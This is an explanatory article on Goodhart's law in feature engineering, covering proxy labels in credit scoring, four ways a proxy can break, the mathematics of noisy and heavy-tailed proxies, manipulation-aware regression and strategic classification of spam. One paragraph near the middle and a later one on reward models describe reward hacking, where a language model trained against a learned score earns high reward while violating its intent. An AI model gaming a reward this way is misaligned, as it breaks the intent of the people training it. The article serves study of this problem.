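# Goodhart's law in feature engineering: how proxy features fail once a model relies on them

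## Proxy features and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it to control an outcome. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, speaking about monetary policy, and people have since applied it to school tests, hospital waiting times and web traffic. In machine learning, the law applies most directly to feature engineering, the work of choosing, combining and transforming raw data to produce the variables a model uses. Predictive models can seldom use the quantity their owners care about, so they use measurable substitutes, or proxies, such as a diagnosis code for an illness or a click for a reader's interest. A proxy that tracked that quantity well in old data may stop doing so after the model goes into use.

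### From business goal to loan decision

A lender that decides on personal loan applications wants to know which applicants would repay, because its goal is to lend at a profit. Repayment is the intended quantity here, meaning what the model's owner wants to know or bring about. Nobody can measure repayment on the day of the application, so the lender uses credit scoring, which the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes as "a statistical technology that quantifies the credit risk" of a borrower.

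The lender has to choose an outcome in its records of old loans as the label, which the model learns to predict. Suppose it chooses "fell 90 days behind within two years". The choice is partly arbitrary. The credit records that the Federal Reserve studied covered 48 months of payments on most accounts, and a model builder could assess borrowers over any period within those months. The label is also the first proxy, since it stands in for whether a borrower repays the loan. A borrower who pays for two years and defaults in the third counts as good, while one who fell behind during an illness and later repaid everything counts as bad. Google's *Datasets*, a training page for engineers, distinguishes direct labels, which are identical to what the model should predict, from proxy labels, which are only similar to it. For instance, if the data doesn't record who owns a bicycle, a column showing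 who recently bought one will do fairly well, though some people buy bicycles as gifts.

The features are the input variables from which the model makes its prediction. The lender might use the number of late payments, the length of the credit history, the share of the credit limit in use and the applicant's income. Each of these is also a proxy. Late payments stand in for reliability, and income for the ability to pay. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes this step as a measurement model, a set of assumptions that links something unobservable to something on record. Even the simplest case, using income as a proxy for a person's social and economic position, assumes that income moves with position and that the figure on file is the person's real income. The paper's example of the second assumption failing is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added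 up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. A lender that totals the deposits in an applicant's bank account could make the same error.

The lender then fits the model. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum, such as *a* × (late payments) + *b* × (years of credit history), and fitting the model means finding the weights, or coefficients, that best reproduce the labels of past borrowers. The score is a third proxy, for the applicant's chance of repaying. Finally, the lender sets a threshold and approves everyone on the right side of it, which makes the model a classifier, a model that assigns each case to a category. Numbers that had only described people now determine who gets money, so anyone who wants a loan or earns a commission on one has a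 reason to care about them.

Engineers accept proxies because the alternatives are usually worse. Some goals cannot be observed. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, published by Google, Martin Zinkevich recommends a first objective that is simple and directly observable, such as whether a user clicked a link, rather than having a model work out whether the user is happy. He adds that colleagues often cannot agree on the true objective. Other outcomes are known too late. A lender that waited for five-year loans to run their course would be fitting its model to applicants from five years ago. Online companies face the same delay when they test a new design, and *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a method for checking whether a quick metric can substitute for the slow outcome they care about. Cost matters too. The lender could interview every applicant's employer, but that would be too expensive for a small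 loan.

Proxies also tend to look good when a team checks them early in a project. Zinkevich notes that most metrics rise together at that stage, including those that nobody is directly optimising.

### Goodhart's remark and its later wording

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the money supply to control inflation. Of the several measures of money available, each bank tended to pick the one with the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated this as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

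*Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) describes one such collapse, which followed a reform that Goodhart had helped to prepare as an economist at the Bank of England. In 1971 the authorities abolished ceilings on bank lending and the cartel through which the large banks had fixed their interest rates. The banks then competed for business by paying more on deposits while keeping loans cheap. At times a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another, a practice officials nicknamed the merry-go-round. M3, the broad measure of money used as the official index, grew at an annual rate of almost 30 percent in one half-year of 1973, far faster than the Bank had expected from past data. Goodhart judged much of the increase artificial and of little significance for the real economy. M1, a narrower measure, stayed close to its expected path.

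The companies on the merry-go-round were earning a margin, and this changed what the statistic meant without their needing to mislead anyone. The immediate cause was a change in the rules under which banks set their rates, rather than a target for M3. This fits how *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) interprets the law, as being about relationships that are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

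Goodhart himself called the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Somewhat broader evidence came later from Andersen's 1985 comparison of developed economies, summarised in *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper. Andersen found that in each country the targeted measure of money related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones. This doesn't show that the targeted relationships collapsed, but it does suggest that people respond to targeting itself.

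The most quoted version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin's work on accountability and used degree results as an example. The more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less useful it is for identifying the better students.

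Goodhart's wording says that a relationship between two variables tends to fail, while Strathern's says, without exception, that a single measure stops being good. Goodhart's wording fits features better. No lender tells applicants to aim for a long credit history, so the feature is never officially a target, but the lender puts pressure on the relationship between credit history and repayment every time it approves a loan because the applicant's history is long. Strathern's wording suits labels and scores, which an algorithm or an organisation does try to maximise.

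Two related ideas date from the same years. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, states that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt both the indicator and the activity it monitors. According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, states that relationships estimated under one policy cannot predict the results of another, because people adapt to the policy. Steele points out that it is less pessimistic than Goodhart's law, because a forecaster who models how people will react may still predict the results correctly.

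### Four ways the link can break

None of these authors defined the failure precisely. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reserves the term "Goodhart effect" for cases in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can occur in the loan pipeline: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

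Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A score reflects an applicant's real prospects plus some error, so a lender that picks the highest scores selects for both good prospects and lucky errors. Some of those applicants are reliable, while others merely had a good few months before applying, and as a group they will repay less well than their scores imply. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls extreme scores back towards the average, removes the predictable shortfall. The two claims are compatible because the correction gives the lender an unbiased forecast of its losses but usually adds no information about which applicants were lucky.

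Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in the data. Suppose most past borrowers had between one and six credit accounts, and those with more accounts in good standing tended to repay better. A lender that seeks out the highest counts will end up with people who have thirty accounts, some of whom may be paying one card with another. The relationship was correct over the range the lender observed. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because mild selection may give no sign of trouble before the relationship fails.

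In causal Goodhart, the lender changes the proxy directly, but repayment does not improve. For example, a lender might see that customers with savings accounts repay more often and open an account for every borrower. If steady earnings caused both the saving and the repayment, the new accounts will not increase repayment, and "has a savings account" will no longer distinguish one applicant from another. Demski and Garrabrant compare the mistake to carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

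Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. Applicants who learn that the lender estimates income from bank deposits can keep moving the same few hundred pounds between two accounts until the deposits look like a salary. Most people have this case in mind when they cite the law. In Demski and Garrabrant's rough ordering, it is the last of the four effects to appear as optimisation grows stronger, after regressional, causal and extremal Goodhart. A pilot that shows no gaming therefore gives little assurance, since applicants have no reason to move money around for a model that is not yet used to make decisions.

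The mechanisms often work together, and none of them makes harm certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal in reference data does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. It adds that this does not mean every proxy turns harmful or that more optimisation always makes things worse. The outcome depends on the measure, the choices available and the setting. Formal models of the law, such as the one in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), are meant to show when the damage is mild and when it is severe.

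### Who or what exploits a proxy

The four mechanisms describe how a proxy weakens ("decoupling"), but not who or what exploits the gap between proxy and goal. That could be the learning algorithm, the people scored, the organisation that uses the score, or a second model trained against it, and each calls for a different remedy.

A learning algorithm uses any pattern that reduces its error on the labels, whether or not the pattern relates to the intended quantity. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a case from Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. The strongest predictors included accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The label recorded strokes that a doctor had diagnosed and billed for, so the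 model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. The proxy failed without any gaming, since no patient altered a record and no hospital intended the result. Label leakage, in which a feature carries information about the outcome that would be missing or useless when the prediction is needed, can also arise without anyone being at fault.

Unlike an algorithm fitted to fixed records, the people being scored can change the data. Manipulation means changing a feature's observed value without changing the quantity it is meant to measure. Zinkevich warns engineers that users of a ranking system will notice which signals it rewards and adjust their posts to match. Manipulation also happens without an algorithm. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both sexes overstated their height, men more often and by larger amounts. However, not every response to a score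 is manipulation. An applicant who pays off old debts to qualify for a loan may both raise their score and become a safer borrower, which a lender should welcome.

The organisation that uses a score may itself prefer a good number to a true one. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target often feel an incentive to show that they met it, and may overlook manipulation by those they regulate so that they can claim success. The American bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products it sold to each customer as a sign of lasting relationships. Thomas and Uminsky report that when managers pressed staff to raise that number, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without the customers' consent. In the loan pipeline, an officer with a monthly quota could re-enter an application with false details until its score cleared the threshold. Audits aimed at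 applicants would miss this because the lender's own employee made the false entries.

The last candidate is another model. To train a language model, developers often build a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers, and then train the language model to score highly. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the familiar problem of systems that earn a high reward while violating the intent behind it, and gives the example of an automated judge that has learned to reward fluent writing. Thomas and Uminsky distinguish this "reward hacking" from human gaming because it typically concerns what happens inside the algorithm. It also differs from ordinary fitting, because a credit model learns from a fixed set of past borrowers, whereas a model trained against a score keeps producing new cases, and the training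 reinforces those that score best. A lender would create the same problem if it let software rewrite loan applications and kept the versions that its own model rated highest.

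## Why a proxy weakens when it is optimised: the mathematics

Even if no applicant reacts to a lender's model, the applicants with the highest scores can perform worse than predicted, because lucky errors raised some of their scores. When applicants react, the errors start to depend on the weights the lender has chosen. Researchers have built separate mathematical models for these two situations, which lead to different advice.

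### Selecting on a noisy proxy

The basic model is *M* = *G* + error, where *M* is the proxy and *G* is the goal. For the lender, *M* is the score and *G* is the applicant's real ability to repay, on the same scale. Suppose *G* and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If an applicant scores 3, the expected value of *G* is 1.5, because *G* and the error have the same distribution and so each accounts for half of the score on average.

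With other variances, the expected goal is *M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(error)). If Var(*G*) is 1 and better records cut the error's variance to 0.25, the expected goal at a score of 3 would be 2.4.

Manheim and Garrabrant use this model for regressional Goodhart, and the damage it describes is mild. An applicant who scores 4 has an expected goal of 2, which is further below the score than before but still higher than the earlier 1.5. A lender that becomes more selective will overestimate its borrowers by more but will still get better borrowers.

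### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

This reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors almost never occur, but real records can contain them more often. Most mistakes in a recorded income are small, but a misplaced decimal point turns £3,000 a month into £30,000, so the highest recorded incomes may be mostly typing errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A common example is the power law, where doubling the size of an error divides its probability by the same factor however large the error is.

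In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) kept the goal and the error independent and varied their distributions. For each combination, they selected the cases with the highest proxy values and calculated the average goal among them as the selected share shrinks towards zero.

When the proxy and the goal are both normally distributed, the selected group's average goal value keeps rising as selection on the proxy gets stricter. The correlation between proxy and goal within that group falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

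When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal among selected cases rises with the threshold and then levels off. This happens because an exponential distribution has no memory, so once an error has passed a given level, the chance that it exceeds that level by a further fixed amount is the same however high the level is. Once the threshold is above 1, every case needs a positive error to be selected, and raising the threshold further cuts the number of good and bad cases in the same proportion. If the error averages 0.1, the average goal levels off at about 0.9, well above the unselected average of 0.5.

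When the error follows a power law, the average goal rises, peaks and then falls back towards 0.5 as the threshold rises. An average of 0.5 is what the lender would get by choosing at random. In one of the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the error's probability density falls as *x* to the power −3.5. With that error and a threshold of 2, the best possible applicant (*G* = 1) is 5.7 times as likely to qualify as the worst (*G* = 0). At a threshold of 11 the ratio is 1.27, and at 101 it is 1.03. Anyone who reaches 101 has an error of at least 100, so a difference of one point in *G* hardly affects who qualifies.

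The correlation that a team measures before using a proxy gives little warning of this. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule that selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal in the whole population. With a correlation of 0.9, the lender should select no less than the top 49 percent. With 0.99 the limit is 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their formula implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative down to roughly the top 2 in 100 billion. A lender could not determine from the correlation alone which kind of error its proxy has. It would have to look at the largest errors, of which it has the fewest examples.

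*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper on reward models, proves a similar result for goals with no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal among cases above a threshold returns to the average for all cases as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, the average goal grows without limit. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary, so the result depends on which can produce the larger extremes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case of two power laws is consistent with this. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the goal at the proxy's highest values.

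### When the error depends on the goal

In these independent cases, extreme selection ends up no worse than choosing at random. It can do worse in the limit only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which large errors are most likely where the goal is worst, and the average goal among the selected falls without bound. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so a lender that checked the error's mean and variance in every band of applicants would find nothing wrong.

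In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied a normally distributed goal and error that depend on each other. They found that if the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between proxy and goal still fades among the highest proxy values, while the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign case. If the error varied more than the goal and tended to move against it, the proxy could be negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and selecting on it would do harm at once.

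Their other example pairs an exponential goal, whose minimum is 0, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is small. A lender would have a similar problem if the applicants with the weakest finances also had the most inflated records. As the threshold rises, the average goal among those selected falls to 0. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a very large error is even stronger evidence of a small goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the term "strong Goodhart" for cases like this, where the average goal falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used it more broadly, for any case in which more optimisation does harm.

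El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system tuned on a measure that underestimated how much past content shapes what a user asks for next. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539 on the goal. They present this toy model as suggestive rather than as evidence about real platforms.

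### Manipulation when everyone faces the same costs

The errors discussed so far existed before the lender chose its model. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) examines errors that people create in response to the model. The lender fits a linear model to clean data, meaning records of past borrowers who had no reason to manipulate their features, and publishes the coefficients. Each new applicant can then shift a feature by an amount *a* at a cost of (*c*/2)*a*², where a higher *c* means the feature is harder to change. The shift has no effect on whether the applicant repays.

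If the feature's coefficient is β, shifting it by *a* adds β*a* to the score. The applicant chooses *a* to maximise β*a* − (*c*/2)*a*². The gain from one more unit is β and its cost is *ca*, so the applicant stops where the two are equal, at *a* = β/*c*. The score rises by β × β/*c* = β²/*c*, and the applicant's total cost is half of that, β²/(2*c*). With several features, the score rises by the sum of β²/*c* over all of them.

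If two features have coefficients of 2 and 1 and cost parameters of 4 and 1, applicants shift the first by 2/4 = 0.5 and the second by 1/1 = 1. These shifts add 2 × 0.5 = 1 point and 1 × 1 = 1 point, so every score is 2 points too high. They cost each applicant (4/2) × 0.5² = 0.5 and (1/2) × 1² = 0.5, for a total of 1. The first feature has twice the weight, but applicants move it only half as far because it is four times as hard to change.

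The lender can correct the scores by lowering the model's intercept, the constant it adds to every score, by 2. This works because the best shift, β/*c*, depends neither on the intercept nor on the applicant's true value. Everyone makes the same shift before and after the correction, so every score returns to what it would have been with honest data. Retraining on the new data would make the same correction, leaving the coefficients unchanged and lowering the intercept. A lender that funded the 100 highest scorers would not need the correction, because the shift does not change the order of applicants.

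However, restoring accuracy doesn't remove the waste, because the applicants still pay 1 each and now get nothing for it. Nobody has an incentive to stop, since an applicant who reported honestly would save 1 but lose 2 points.

The result assumes that inflating the score is equally hard for everyone and that a point on the score is worth the same to everyone. It also assumes that the lender either knows how hard it is to inflate the score or learns the amount of inflation from new data.

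### Costs that grow with the feature

A fixed cost per unit is unrealistic for some features, since adding £1,000 to reported sales is easier for a large company than for a market stall. Hennessy and Goodhart also consider costs that depend on the shift relative to the true value *x*. In the quadratic version, a shift of *a* costs (*c*/2)*a*²/*x*, and the best shift is β*x*/*c*. Everyone inflates the feature by the same percentage, so people with high true values gain the most points and changing the intercept cannot correct all the scores.

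The lender has to lower the coefficient instead. It needs to post a coefficient *b* for which *b*(1 + *b*/*c*) equals the coefficient from the clean data. If that coefficient is 2 and *c* is 4, *b* is about 1.46. Applicants respond by inflating the feature by about 37 percent, and 1.46 × 1.37 gives the original 2. An applicant with a true value of 3 reports about 4.1 and contributes 6 points, the same as under honest reporting.

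This correction isn't always available. For a feature that lowers the score, such as late payments, the equation has no solution if the coefficient's absolute value is greater than *c*/4. Beyond that point, a heavier penalty makes applicants hide so many late payments that the effective penalty shrinks.

Both corrections are examples of a general procedure. For each candidate set of coefficients, the lender calculates what its past borrowers would have reported under those coefficients, and chooses the set that predicts best on these simulated reports. This requires knowing how hard each feature is to manipulate. Economists have tested a related estimator in a field experiment in Kenya.

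### What ridge and lasso penalties do

Engineers often shrink a model's coefficients to reduce overfitting, a separate problem from manipulation. A model with large coefficients may have overfitted, meaning that it has fitted chance patterns in its training data. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, and lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values.

Hennessy and Goodhart show that ridge and lasso penalties also limit manipulation. If manipulating each feature has the same quadratic cost *c*, score inflation is the sum of the squared coefficients divided by *c*, and ridge penalises that sum directly. Lasso corresponds to a cost that is negligible for shifts up to about 1 and prohibitive beyond that. Everyone then shifts each feature with a nonzero coefficient by about 1, so the inflation is about the sum of the absolute coefficients, which lasso penalises.

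When costs are equal, a lower intercept already restores accuracy, so the remaining benefit of a heavier penalty is that applicants waste less. A lender that cares only about prediction error will ignore this benefit, and Hennessy and Goodhart prove that it will choose a lighter ridge penalty than a planner who also counts the applicants' costs. Averaging different models can also reduce waste. Suppose one model has coefficients of 2 and 0, another has 0 and 2, and every feature has *c* = 1. Each applicant spends 2 under either model alone, but only 1 under their average, which has coefficients of 1 and 1.

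Penalties matter more for accuracy when an institution cannot adjust the intercept. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) examines decision makers who can only drop features and set a single ridge penalty, while the intercept stays at its clean-data value. If the remaining features are all equally easy to manipulate, one penalty shrinks them appropriately, and keeping an easily manipulated feature that predicts well can be better than removing it. If some are easier to manipulate than others, a single penalty will be too weak for some features and too strong for others. Dropping a feature makes most sense when a less manipulable one carries much of the same information. In one of the paper's four-feature examples, the best choice is to drop the most predictive feature and keep a close substitute that is harder to manipulate.

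### Unequal costs and reversed rankings

In all these models, every applicant has the same ability to manipulate, but real applicants differ. One may have an accountant, or a relative willing to lend money for a month, while another has neither.

Suppose a model has one feature, with a coefficient of 2. Applicant A has a true value of 3 and *c* = 4, while applicant B has a true value of 2 and *c* = 1. With honest reports, A would score 6 and B would score 4. Instead, A shifts the feature by 2/4 = 0.5, reports 3.5 and scores 7. B shifts it by 2/1 = 2, reports 4 and scores 8, overtaking A despite having a lower true value. Lowering the intercept reduces both scores equally, so it cannot restore the order. The lender could subtract 1 point from A and 4 from B, but only if it knew each applicant's *c*.

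The lender can, however, lower the coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, A shifts by only 0.25 and scores 3.25, while B shifts by 1 and scores 3. The order is right again, but the gap is 0.25 points instead of the true 2. The lender has discarded real information about A and B to reduce the false information. In this example, the order is correct for any positive coefficient below 4/3.

Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, found the same divide for programmes that admit people above a threshold, such as subsidised help with building a credit record. Applicants stop manipulating once they reach the threshold. If they can all raise their scores by the same amount, the programme can raise its threshold by that amount and admit exactly the people it would benefit. If one group can gain 0.90 and another only 0.35, no single threshold can do this. A threshold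 of 0.90 keeps out everyone the programme would harm, but it also excludes people in the second group whose expected benefit is between 0 and 0.55. Separate thresholds would solve the problem if the programme can see each applicant's group and may treat the groups differently.

### Why a lender should underuse its data

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) addresses how far a lender should lower the coefficient if it cannot observe anyone's costs. In its model, each person has a natural value, which they would report if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability. The reported value is the natural value plus the posted weight times the gaming ability. The example above fits this model if gaming ability is 1/*c*, or 0.25 for A and 1 for B. The lender wants to predict the natural value, so the right weight on clean data is 1.

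If natural value and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and the lender chooses the best intercept for its weight β, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term comes from giving too little weight to real differences between people. The second comes from differences in gaming ability, and it rises steeply because a higher weight encourages more manipulation and magnifies its effect on the score.

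| Posted weight | How the lender arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the feature | 1.00 |
| 1 | Uses the weight from clean data | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Retrains until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Chooses the best weight in advance and keeps to it | 0.29 |

In this example, a lender that keeps the clean-data weight does no better than one that ignores the feature. Retraining helps a great deal. When people respond to a weight of 1, a regression on their data gives a new weight of 0.5. When they respond to 0.5, the regression gives 0.8, and when they respond to 0.8, it gives 0.61. The weight eventually settles at 0.68.

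Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the best weight is lower still. At 0.68 the lender makes the best use of the data it receives, so a slightly lower weight barely worsens its predictions from those data, while the reduction in manipulation makes the data noticeably more informative. The lower weight, 0.59, is hard to maintain. Once people respond to it, their data are so much cleaner that a regression gives a weight of 0.74, so retraining on schedule would undo the policy. Competition adds to the pressure, since a bank that deliberately underused its data would be at a disadvantage against banks that did not. Frankel and Kartik suggest that this could justify government intervention.

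The result holds only if people differ in gaming ability and the lender doesn't value that ability much for its own sake. If people did not differ, the lender could recover everyone's natural value exactly, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. A college might value gaming ability, because a student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses, and the advice can then reverse. If people with high natural values game much less than others, manipulation narrows the differences between people, and a higher weight widens them again. The best weight can then exceed 1, though it remains below the level at which retraining would settle.

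### When encouraging manipulation helps

Frankel and Kartik's advice also depends on people being able to manipulate by any amount. Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, consider borrowers who can either raise a feature by one fixed amount or leave it alone. A company might either use a particular accounting trick or not. The cost of raising the feature varies between borrowers, up to some maximum.

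The earlier pair of applicants shows how this changes the advice. A's true value is still 3 and B's is 2, and the clean-data coefficient is 2, but the only possible shift is now 1.5, which costs A 2 and B 1. If the lender cautiously lowers the coefficient to 1, the shift adds 1.5 points. Only B makes it, so B outscores A by 3.5 to 3. If the lender keeps the coefficient at 2, the shift adds 3 points and both applicants make it. A then scores 9 and B scores 7, and lowering the intercept by 3 restores their true scores of 6 and 4.

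Gamba and Hennessy prove that a lender can recover all of its lost accuracy this way if the feature is so predictive that even the most reluctant borrower would manipulate it at the clean-data coefficient. In their simulations, when the feature is strongly predictive, the lender does best with a coefficient above the clean-data one, which pushes the remaining borrowers into manipulating. When the feature is only weakly predictive, the lender does better with a lower coefficient that discourages nearly everyone. In both cases the lender aims to make borrowers behave alike, because the accuracy loss comes from differences in manipulation rather than manipulation itself. However, the policy is good only for prediction, because every borrower pays for a shift that the lender then cancels.

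The result does not carry over to quadratic costs, under which borrowers can always choose a slightly larger or smaller shift. Gamba and Hennessy find that the best coefficients are then almost identical to those that repeated retraining would settle on. A Northern Finance Association conference abstract on the same credit-scoring problem, with quadratic costs only, concludes that a lender able to commit to a model should discourage manipulation by slightly lowering the coefficient and slightly raising the intercept. The higher intercept reduces manipulation because the borrowers' reward is a lower interest rate, and a borrower whom the model already rates as safe has little interest left to save.

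## Words in spam filters

Spam filtering gave researchers an early example of people changing features to get past a classifier. These changes have a drawback for the spammer, because making a message look harmless can also make it less effective.

### From a message to a score

The statistical filters of the early 2000s treated a message as a collection of words. Each word in the vocabulary was a feature, with a value of 1 if the message contained it and 0 if not. People had labeled old messages as spam or legitimate mail.

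A common method, naive Bayes, sets a word's weight by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. If "refund" appears in 8 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate messages, its weight is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. If "agenda" appears in 0.5 percent of spam and 5 percent of legitimate messages, its weight is the natural logarithm of 0.1, or about −2.3. In its simplest form, the filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The method is called naive because it treats every word as separate evidence, even though some words usually occur together.

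A spam filter is meant to predict whether the recipient wants a message, and it uses the message's words as a proxy. A spammer earns money when someone follows a link or places an order, and many different wordings can lead a reader to do that. The spammer could therefore change a few words and lose almost no income, but the change could move the filter's score as much as a real difference between two messages would.

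In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the filter's designer anticipates the spammer's best changes. In 2005, Lowd and Meek found that spammers could get much of their blocked spam past word-based filters by adding words typical of legitimate mail. Both studies tested simple filters of this kind, so they are now of historical interest.

### Publishing a rule and raising the bar

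*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) turned the spammer's problem into a general model. Its opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. That number predicts pupils' success well until parents start buying books they never read. In the model, a designer publishes a classifier, and each person then decides whether to change their features, at a known cost. The designer wants to classify people correctly by their original features. Unlike earlier work that treated the contest as zero-sum, the model allows both sides to gain from a correct decision, as when a good college admits a good student.

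Suppose a rule accepts anyone whose feature *x* is 5 or more, and people with an original value of 5 or more are the ones who deserve acceptance. Acceptance is worth 2, and each unit of *x* costs 1 to add. Someone at 4 pays 1 to reach the bar and gains 2. Someone at 3 pays 2 and breaks even. If people who break even go ahead, everyone from 3 up gets in. (Hardt and colleagues assume that such people stay put, which changes the result only at the boundary.)

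The designer can restore the right set by raising the bar to 7, since only people who started at 5 or more will then find it worth reaching. As with the lowered intercept in the linear model of manipulation, this works because everyone can move up by the same amount. However, a person at 5, who deserved acceptance all along, loses 2 by moving up to the bar and gains 2 from acceptance, so they end up no better off than if the designer had rejected them.

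With ten people, one at each whole number from 0 to 9, the choice looks like this:

| Bar | Lowest original value admitted | Mistakes | Average cost of reaching the bar for the five qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Two unqualified people admitted | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | One unqualified person admitted | 0.2 |
| 7 | 5 | None | 0.6 |
| 8 | 6 | One qualified person rejected | 1.2 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the last column the social burden. They prove that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores manipulation also imposes a higher burden, provided that a better apparent outcome always takes more effort to reach and a worse one takes none. In the example, a bar of 8 is worse for everyone than 7, but the choice between 5, 6 and 7 depends on how much the designer cares about the people being classified. They also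 show that the burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, and that the gap between groups widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

Filters that rely on words can also block legitimate email. A pharmacy that writes to customers about their prescriptions uses many of the words found in drug spam. If a provider tightens its filter to catch spammers who have reworded their messages, the pharmacy has to reword its messages too or accept that some won't arrive.

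### A test on social-network spam

Hardt and colleagues' solution is simplest when changing a feature by one unit takes a fixed amount of effort, which can differ between features. Their algorithm then uses these amounts as the weights, and the labelled examples determine only the threshold. A feature's weight depends on how hard it is to change, regardless of how well it predicts, because if a rule gave an easily changed feature more weight than the effort justified, everyone would use that feature to pass.

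They tried this on 7,076 "tips", short posts about places on the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of which were spam. They kept the 15 of 60 available features that best separated spam from other posts, and set the penalty for changing each one by hand. The penalty for removing links, phone numbers or contact details was 1 per standard deviation, since a spam post loses much of its value without them. The penalty was also 1 for gaining followers, but only 0.1 for adding words or capital letters.

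Hardt and colleagues compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that takes no account of manipulation. A program stood in for spammers, moving each post to wherever was most profitable under the cost function. To make the test harder for their algorithm, they gave it a slightly wrong cost function and added to the true one a term that grew with the square of the distance moved. The algorithm still beat the standard classifier, even when posts could move only a little.

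Hardt and colleagues showed their accuracy results in graphs, and *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced the experiment and gives figures. A linear classifier that ignored manipulation was 81 percent accurate when posts were unchanged and about 54 percent accurate when they were manipulated. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69 percent when manipulation costs were almost exactly as it assumed, but fell to 50 percent as the squared part of the cost grew. These results are less favourable than the original ones. A new method trained on the correct costs scored about 80 percent, close to the accuracy without manipulation.

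A defence of this kind therefore depends on an accurate estimate of how hard it is for people to change their features. In another test in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, on artificial data, people could change two features only together, along a curve. A defence that assumed they could change one feature freely scored 52 percent, while a classifier that ignored manipulation scored 89 percent. After learning the shape of the curve, the defence scored 98 percent.

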